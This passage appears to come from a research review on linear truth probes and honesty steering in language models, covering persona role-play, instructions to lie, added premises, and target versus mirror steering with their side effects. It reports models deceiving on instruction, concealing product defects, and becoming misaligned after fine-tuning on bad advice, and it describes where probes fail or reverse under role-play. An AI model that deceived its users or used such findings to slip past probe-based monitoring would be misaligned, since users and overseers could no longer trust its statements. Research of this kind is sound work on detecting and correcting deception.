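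If the direction tracks the role's belief, the truth may still be readable elsewhere in the activation. *Truth-value judgment in language models* (Schouten, Bloem and colleagues, 2024) describes an earlier experiment with short stories about a character who may be mistaken. Linear probes could recover both what the character believed and what an all-knowing narrator would believe. A similar test for role-play would be to label every answer by its truth, train one probe on many roles and try it on a role left out of training.

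Asking the model to step out of character is a weaker test. *Still no lie detector for LLMs* points out that the request is itself part of the context, so no prompt can take the model outside the "language game" it is playing. When Lampinen's team added an exchange in which the model criticized its own claims about chakras, the readings moved only partway back. The model might have partly recovered its earlier belief, or it might have taken on the role of a critic.

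### Orders to lie and added premises

An instruction to lie is a simpler change of context. *When Truthful Representations Flip Under Deceptive Instructions?* told models either to judge statements honestly or to be deceptive and judge them incorrectly. Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy on plain affirmative statements fell from 97% under the honest instruction to 10% under the deceptive one. Mistral-7B mostly did not follow the deceptive instruction, and its accuracy stayed at 92%.

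Whether the model was instructed to answer honestly or deceptively, a linear probe could predict the coming "True" or "False" from the activation just before the answer. The paper suggests that the model keeps its knowledge of the facts and that later layers reverse the answer, but the probes cannot establish this. The researchers trained a separate probe for each instruction, and the labels were reversed under the deceptive one. Multiplying a truth probe's weights by −1 makes it predict the reversed labels, so the probes would do equally well whether the direction stayed the same or reversed. Applying the probe from the honest condition to activations from the deceptive one would distinguish the two cases.

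The paper has better evidence about where the instruction takes effect. The researchers used a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites each activation as a combination of a few active features. In Llama, the average features under the honest and deceptive instructions diverged between layers 10 and 16. The gap was largest at layer 16 in Llama and layer 21 in Gemma-2-9B. Honest and neutral instructions gave nearly identical features throughout. But the deceptive instruction also changes the role, the wording and the upcoming answer, so the shift may not be specific to truth.

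Context can also change a truth probe's output when nobody lies or plays a role. Schouten and colleagues gave Llama-2-7B school science questions with or without premises. For example, one question asks when New York's days are shortest, and the premise that December is in New York's winter supports the answer "December" and contradicts "June". At layer 14, a logistic probe trained on examples with premises gave supported answers an average probability of 0.91 and contradicted ones 0.11. Without premises, the average was 0.49.

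A probe's reading should respond to relevant evidence, but when the probes were trained without premises, a string of random characters or an unrelated sentence often moved the reading about as much as a real premise did. Training with premises reduced this error but did not eliminate it. The researchers found no layer at which a probe was unaffected by the premises but still separated right answers from wrong ones.

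They also tested whether changing the probe's reading of a premise changes its reading of the conclusion. In layers 8 to 14 of Llama-2-13B, they shifted the premises' activations towards "false" by the distance between the average true and average false activation. The probe then gave supported conclusions a lower probability of being true, by up to about ten percentage points, and contradicted conclusions a higher one. The truth direction therefore seems to play a part in drawing inferences, although the experiment measured only the probe's output and not the model's answers.

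### Falsehoods that a persona would believe

In *Truth probes follow the persona, but the answer doesn't go through them*, Ghosh (2026) gave models from four families (Qwen, Llama, Gemma and OLMo) the persona of a European scholar living in 1500. With the persona, the models said that 41% to 89% of the false beliefs of that time were true, compared with 3% to 6% without it. The truth probes' readings of these statements also shifted towards "true".

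Removing the truth directions undid only 0% to 13% of the persona's effect, which suggests that the persona does not change the answer mainly by changing the truth reading. For example, if the persona raised the share of falsehoods that a model accepts from 5% to 65%, undoing 13% of that 60-point rise would still leave the share at about 57%.

Ghosh also tested a probe at the position where the model writes its answer. Its readings correlated with the answers at 0.82 to 0.94, yet it accounted for only 1% to 18% of the effect. Results were similar when models wrote full sentences and when light fine-tuning replaced the prompt. Ghosh concludes that some other feature at the answer's position carries the persona's influence, but is less sure of this mechanism than of the effect. Ghosh tested only linear probes.

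A direction is readable if a probe can predict a property from it, and the model uses it if changing it alone changes the answer. Ghosh's truth directions were clearly readable, but the models made little use of them when answering as the scholar. The models might still depend on these directions when answering a plain factual question.

*When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (Sturgeon, Africa and Black, 2026) also found that a persona changes a model's statements far more than its truth readings. The researchers studied ten historical figures and five typical characters from past eras. For each, they compared falsehoods the person would have accepted with falsehoods on the same topics that the person would have rejected. Darwin, for instance, would have accepted that light travels through an invisible ether. Both kinds are false, so truth alone cannot explain a difference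 between them.

On a scale where the average false statement scores 0 and the average true one scores 1, fine-tuning Llama-3.3-70B on answers written in character raised the accepted falsehoods by only 0.05, although the model stayed in character on 98% of questions about its identity. When a user replied that many experts disagreed, the model stood by these falsehoods 14% of the time, compared with 65% for truths that the character would also have known.

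Deeper training had more effect. Training the model on a written account of a character's outlook and on the character's reflections about itself raised the accepted falsehoods by 0.12, and the model defended them 62% of the time. Training on bad medical advice, which can make a model behave harmfully in unrelated areas (emergent misalignment), caused the largest change, raising falsehoods that denied or excused historical atrocities by 0.28. In these cases it is more plausible that the model's own view of the facts had begun to change.

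The probe was trained on plain text, and at layers 24 to 30 of 80 it did no better than chance on statements in chat format. Sturgeon and colleagues therefore used layer 56, where its AUROC was still 0.92. A change of format can make a truth probe fail even without role-play, much as adding a question and an answer cue did in the experiments of Poulis and colleagues.

Sturgeon's team also fitted a direction that separates the falsehoods a persona would accept from those it would reject. This direction was almost perpendicular to the truth direction, with a cosine of −0.003. The result fits Ghosh's conclusion that a different feature carries the persona's answers, but the support is weak because a low ordinary cosine can be misleading.

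### Steering a model towards honesty

Other researchers have tried to make models more truthful by adding a direction. The best-known early method is inference-time intervention, which Li and colleagues introduced in 2023. They found directions associated with true statements using labelled probes, contrast-consistent search or a difference of means. They then shifted the activations along these directions at inference time, while the model was writing its answers, and it made fewer false claims.

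A 2026 experiment used an honesty direction in Llama-3.3-70B. The researchers wrote 50 scenarios and had the model answer each under an honest and a malicious system prompt. They averaged the activations over each response and trained a logistic probe to separate the two groups. Let v be its direction, z = v·h a token's projection onto it, and m the boundary between honest and dishonest. They compared three ways of steering:

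- **Fixed:** add the same multiple of v to every token.
- **Target:** if z is below m, move the token to a set value z* on the honest side, so h′ = h + (z* − z)v.
- **Mirror:** if z is below m, push the token across the boundary in proportion to its distance from it. A full reflection is h′ = h + 2(m − z)v.

Steering worked best near layer 26 of 80. Fine-tuning Llama on risky financial advice lowered its honesty score on the MASK benchmark from 56.3% to 46.2%. Target steering with a direction taken from the original model raised the fine-tuned model's score to 79.4%, so fine-tuning had not changed the relevant direction enough to make the original one useless.

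Steering had serious side effects. To measure them, the researchers compared the steered and unsteered original Llama on ordinary requests. A win rate of 50% means steering did no harm.

| Steering method | MASK honesty, fine-tuned model | Win rate on ordinary requests, original model |
|---|---|---|
| None | 46.2% | 50% |
| Target | 79.4% | about 9% |
| Mirror | 74.6% | about 42% |

The difference arises because many tokens in ordinary answers lie close to the boundary. Suppose the boundary is at 0 and the target at 2. A token at −0.1 moves by 2.1 under target steering but by 0.2 under a full reflection. A dishonest token at −2 moves by 4 under both. Mirror steering scores about five points lower on honesty but does far less damage, so its 74.6% is the more useful result.

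Steering along the same direction also helped when no prompt asked for lies. In a game where hidden impostors must deceive the other players, applying target steering to the impostors raised the other players' win rate from 49% to 95%. But the fine-tuned model still gave harmful or otherwise misaligned answers 24% of the time under target steering, down from 41%.

The training prompts in that experiment told the model how to behave, so the resulting direction may partly encode a malicious role. Glover's *Caught and Corrected* avoids this problem by collecting deception that nobody requested. Glover gave four models 48 situations with an inconvenient fact, such as a defect in a product they were selling. Another model graded the replies, and the direction was the difference between the mean activations for honest and deceptive replies. It detected deception with an AUROC of 0.84 to 0.97, even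 though the comparison was only between replies to the same situation.

Glover then added an explicit order to hide the problem. Steering raised the share of honest replies from 0–7% to 77–99%. With a prompt asking for honesty "even if the truth is inconvenient", only 1–11% of replies were honest. This shows that steering can override a competing instruction, but a random vector of the same size would be a useful further control.

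The examples suggest that steering made the model more likely to disclose bad news, but not necessarily more accurate. In one example, a battery had lost about 40% of its capacity in six months. The steered model disclosed the defect but said that the battery "degrades completely" and was "unfixable". The grader rated this reply as containing no deception. This fits Glover's finding that the direction mainly tracks concealment, since a model steered away from concealment can still exaggerate.

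### Why adding can work when removing does little

These results need not contradict Ghosh's. Removing a direction measures how much of an effect normally passes through it, while adding one measures whether later layers respond to a shift of any size along it.

In a simple case, a model calls a statement true if y = x + r is above zero, where x is the projection onto the truth direction and r is a feature of the persona. An old falsehood has these values:

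| | x | r | y | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No persona | −3 | 0 | −3 | False |
| Persona | −2 | 6 | 4 | True |
| Persona, x removed | 0 | 6 | 6 | True |
| Persona, −5 added to x | −7 | 6 | −1 | False |

The persona raises y by 7, but only 1 of that comes from x. Removing x from both runs therefore reduces the persona's effect to 6, a drop of about 14%. Steering still changes the answer because it shifts x by 5, five times as much as the persona does.

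The size of the intervention may well explain much of the contrast in practice. When Schouten's team moved premises only as far as the natural distance between true and false, the reading of the conclusion changed by at most ten points. Glover's steering worked at a strength of 1.2 in one model but produced repetitive, incoherent text at 2.0. A vector that works so close to the strength at which the text breaks down may be pushing activations well outside their normal range.

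Redundancy is another possible explanation. If several directions carry the same information, as in the deception experiments of Boxo and colleagues, the model can still use the others after one is removed. In the example, r could then partly be a second copy of the truth signal, one that the probe missed. This would weaken Ghosh's conclusion, because the answer might still depend on truth through directions that were never removed.

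Later layers could also rebuild a signal after researchers remove it, for instance by copying it from tokens that were left unchanged. That could be one reason the single-layer changes in *Stories in Space* faded so quickly, but it is still unknown whether models restore an erased truth signal in this way. Researchers could help answer this by removing the direction at every layer and token, then checking with new probes whether it has returned.

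The results may be easiest to reconcile if the experiments concern different directions. Ghosh removed directions for the truth of statements. The honesty vector for Llama came from comparing a malicious role with an honest one, so adding it may weaken the role itself, which in the example would mean lowering r instead of x. Steering would then work through the kind of feature that Ghosh holds responsible for the persona's answers. Researchers could test this by adding an honesty vector to a model playing the scholar of 1500 while holding its truth reading fixed. If its answers still became correct, the vector would not be working through the truth direction.

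### When steering fails or backfires

Glover's deception direction was readable across 17 to 60 layers, depending on the model, but restored honesty in only 3 to 9 of them. In the smallest Gemma model, it did so only around layers 14 and 16. The honesty vector worked best about a third of the way through Llama, but halfway through Qwen3.6-27B.

Even at a suitable layer, the effect of steering can depend on the persona the model is playing. *Personas Seem to Shape How Models Represent Behaviours* extracted directions for traits such as assertiveness while models played different personas. The directions, the results of steering and the performance of probes all varied with the persona. A vector taken from the default assistant may therefore work least well when the model is playing another role, which is when an operator is most likely to need it.

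Lampinen's team fitted a direction at the token before Gemma's answer and added it to make "Yes" more likely. This worked when there was no earlier conversation, but after the conversation about chakras, adding the same direction made "No" more likely. After the conversation about consciousness, it still worked roughly as intended, so success in one long conversation does not guarantee success in another.

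Target and mirror steering have another weakness, because they use the honesty reading to decide which tokens to change. If role-play reversed that reading, as it reversed the truth reading in Gemma, both methods would leave dishonest tokens unchanged and push honest ones the wrong way.
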